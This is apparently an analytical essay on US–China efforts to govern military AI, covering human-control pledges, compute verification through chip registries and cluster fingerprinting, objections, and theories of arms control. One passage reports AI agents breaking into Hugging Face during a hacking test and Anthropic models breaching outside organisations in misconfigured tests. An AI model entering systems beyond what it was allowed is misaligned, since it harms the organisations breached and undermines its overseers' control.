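Yet outsiders could hardly tell whether either side obeyed, because a missile strike has the same effects whether an officer or a program ordered it. To find out, one state would have to examine another's command systems, which are among its most sensitive secrets. This behaviour is therefore about as hard to verify as the software. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

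The wording is also uncertain. Bessent spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major military actions", which are different rules. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention the military. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement from the talks. In the same report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council think tank warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Bessent's wording might allow an officer to approve every recommendation within seconds, which would defeat its purpose.

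A rule against a visible harm, such as attacking another country's power grid, is easier to check, but the victim still has to identify the attacker. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

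The developers in these cases investigated the breaches and published their findings, but a government that had sent the agents deliberately would have had a strong reason to stay silent. The breaches also happened during testing, so a rule that covered only deployed products would not have applied to them.

### The case for counting chips

Other researchers are more hopeful about computing hardware. In 2023 Mauricio Baker reviewed how states had verified nuclear agreements and considered what this implied for AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those managed in nuclear arms control. The preparations would include methods for checking hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could quickly extend.

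A year later Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large concentrations of it can be detected, suppliers can deny it to particular users, it comes in countable units, and few companies make the most advanced chips. They also warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

A full system of verification would have four steps:

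1. A registry records each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre.
2. Inspectors check that the chips are where the registry places them, and use satellite images and other intelligence to look for unregistered sites.
3. Each data centre keeps a tamper-resistant record of its activity.
4. Inspectors test samples of that record against the operator's account of what the chips did.

Governments could limit either a data centre's speed or the total computation in a training run, but inspectors can't verify the second kind of limit by counting chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁰ operations a second and 10²⁵ operations as examples of such limits. A data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would complete 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Inspectors who had only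 counted its chips would know that it could exceed the training limit, but not whether it had.

To check training itself, inspectors need the records in the last two steps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting digital fingerprints of the traffic at the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from data. It changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal the contents. Inspectors could later ask for a sample of the original traffic and check that it produces the same code. Someone would still have to work out from this raw evidence whether the operator had obeyed the agreement.

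| Task | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Analysts map them from satellite images and public records | Reliable detection of small or disguised sites |
| Locate chips | Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates where a chip is | Location checks that a determined owner can't evade |
| Check a training run | Researchers have tested methods on small language models | Checks on the largest runs, in data centres that a rival state controls |
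| Prevent a forbidden run | Governments deny export licences to some buyers | Chips that refuse to exceed a limit or stop without a renewed licence |

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, claim that credible mechanisms already exist for halting dangerous training worldwide, but concede that some are not ready for use, particularly those that require changes to hardware. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), a joint US–Chinese paper, is more cautious. It says that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept requires more research, testing and consultation with officials and companies.

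*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce agreements through hardware, but assesses only their technical feasibility. It reasonably leaves legal, commercial and sovereignty problems to other research, but Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism rests on those problems. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's inequality, the technical research shows how inspectors might learn enough to detect violations. Whether they could do so without learning so much that they threaten the inspected state's security remains largely untested, because no agreement yet allows one government to inspect another's AI data centres.

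### Four objections

#### Efficiency gains

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If better methods cut the required computation by two-thirds each year, the same capability would need about 3,600 chips and five megawatts two years later. A developer willing to train for a year instead of 90 days would need fewer than 900 chips and little more than one megawatt.

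Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the limit, based on tests of what models can do. Rival governments would have to accept the panel's decisions as binding. The 1987 ozone treaty offers a precedent, since its parties can vote to tighten the schedules for chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement, although that treaty did not limit their weapons.

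A lower limit also brings more companies, universities and hospitals under inspection, which exposes more secrets. Efficiency gains could therefore push computing hardware towards the dead zone, as new uses did with satellites in the 1970s. An outdated limit might still be useful because it would delay the systems that need the most computation.

#### Secret sites

A hidden data centre needs electricity and chips, and its staff may talk. Suppose satellite images, power records, chip sales and informants each have an independent 25 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 68 per cent. If the site is too small for images or power records to help, the chance falls to 44 per cent. In the earlier numerical example, deterrence required a 50 per cent chance of exposure, so inspections would deter the large site but not the small one.

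Chip sales will also be less informative as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy while it developed its own, although he thought it was many years behind. A registry would then need Chinese factories to declare their output. It would also have to record who uses each chip. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, partly because Chinese customers could rent computing power in other countries without owning any hardware.

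#### Copied weights

Inspecting data centres does little to control a model that already exists, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training it. The timing of an agreement therefore matters more than it did for nuclear weapons, because states can dismantle warheads and count those that remain, but nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

#### Commercial secrets

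Chemical companies accepted international inspectors, but biotechnology companies resisted them. Like the biotechnology companies, AI developers have valuable methods that change quickly. Digital fingerprints could reduce how much inspectors see, but developers and their governments would have to trust the equipment that made the fingerprints.

Experience with auditors may change the companies' attitude toward inspection. Chemical firms were already used to inspectors, and American AI developers are now preparing for outside audits. But a company will find an auditor it hires much less threatening than an inspector from a rival state.

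### The record up to December 2026

A test of the theories against recent events has to distinguish between governments talking, making promises, and accepting verified limits, meaning written restrictions with an agreed way to check them. Most of the international activity in 2025 was talk. In February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and in August the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI.

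The main events of 2026 involved Washington and Beijing. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described a September meeting as their first AI dialogue, although their officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, after Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that they meant to share practices for testing advanced models.

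In November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Companies made the more specific promises. At the end of September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan built on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The internal controls are meant,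 among other things, to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

| Event of 2026 | Who took part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September dialogue | American and Chinese officials | Talks |
| AI incident channel | The two governments | Promise to communicate |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Promise, with audits due later |
| Understanding on human control | Trump and Xi | Promise, with no known means of checking |
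| "Joint guardrails" | Trump and Xi | Promise of further talks |

None of these is a verified limit between states. The accord comes closest to having a means of verification, but it is a voluntary agreement between companies and their own government.

### What each theory predicts

The power theory predicts that the United States will accept common rules that preserve its lead and reject those that would reduce it, and that China will refuse any freeze that keeps it behind, as the Soviet Union did in 1964. The record so far fits these predictions. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, and the new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restrictions. China also had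 a reason to be accommodating that had little to do with AI safety. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing urgently needs to stop the spiral of export controls.

Theories of information and design predict verified limits only where inspections can detect cheating without revealing too much. They also predict a cap on large data centres before any limit on military software. Neither existed by December 2026. This fits the theories but does not show that verification was the obstacle, because neither government has publicly proposed such a limit and seen it fail over inspections. The understanding on human control also matches Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour, but this is weak support because governments with no interest in arms control might also make a promise that nobody can check.

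The strongest evidence for the norms theory is that two rivals publicly endorsed human control. Leaders would make such statements if a norm were spreading, but also if they wanted to look responsible. Neither leader is known to have given up a weapon because of the promise. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, so he was hardly treating restraint as a general duty.

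The theory about experts requires their proposals to precede the governments' decisions. The July letter from AI laboratory employees came before the September dialogue, so it passes this hoop test. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the danger of losing control to superintelligence, but this was too late to have influenced the Shenzhen meeting. To show that the letter mattered, a researcher would need evidence that officials discussed it or adopted an idea from it.

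Domestic politics may explain Trump's change of position better. In September he publicly rejected guardrails, and two months later he announced joint ones. KJZZ reports that growing technology outages in the meantime led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters of both parties in the midterm elections had opposed unchecked growth in data centres. But Xi may have asked for the announcement, or Trump may have wanted an achievement to bring home. Records of the White House's preparations for the trip could help decide between these explanations.

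The timing theory predicts vague rules while a technology is new, and states have produced vague rules. Every other theory allows for the same result, so the events of 2026 hardly help to distinguish between the theories. If those events were 90 per cent likely under one theory and 80 per cent likely under its rival, a researcher who started with even odds would end up only 53 per cent confident in the first theory.

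### Observations that would count against each theory

The next two years could provide better tests if researchers write down the predictions now. The table uses the end of 2028 as the deadline.

| Theory | What would count against it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Power | The United States accepts a cap that removes its lead in computing without a comparable concession, or China accepts a freeze that keeps it behind |
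| Information and design | The two states admit each other's inspectors to their military AI software, or refuse to let them count chips although officials on both sides consider that sufficient and safe |
| Norms | A government openly lets a machine order a major attack, and other states that endorsed human control barely object |
| Experts and domestic politics | Governments agree on a limit that no outside expert had proposed, under the same leaders and without new public pressure |
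| Timing | The United States and China bring strict, verified limits into force while they still disagree about what AI will do |

Some of these would be hard to observe. Officials rarely publish their private assessments of inspections, so testing that part of the information theory may require archives or leaks. Researchers may never be able to test the norms theory, because a government that had let a machine order an attack could deny it.

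Vaynman and Volpe's forecast also needs a fixed meaning, because the Biological Weapons Convention counted as partial support for their theory. If the forecast is that states will not agree on verified limits to military AI, the promise made in Shenzhen does not contradict it, and more promises of that kind would not either. A treaty that allowed each side to inspect the other's military AI systems would contradict it. A verified cap on the size of all large data centres would not, because it would not single out military use. But such a cap would contradict the broader view that AI as a whole cannot be brought under arms control, and it would be the most informative agreement for testing the timing theory.

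If there is still no verified limit at the end of 2028, the reason will be more informative than the absence itself. If talks collapsed because one side would not let inspectors count its chips, that would support the information theory. If the United States refused to discuss any cap while it was ahead, the power theory would gain more support. The next opportunity for evidence is the meeting planned between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written text on the guardrails from that meeting would at least show whether they apply to chips, models or conduct.
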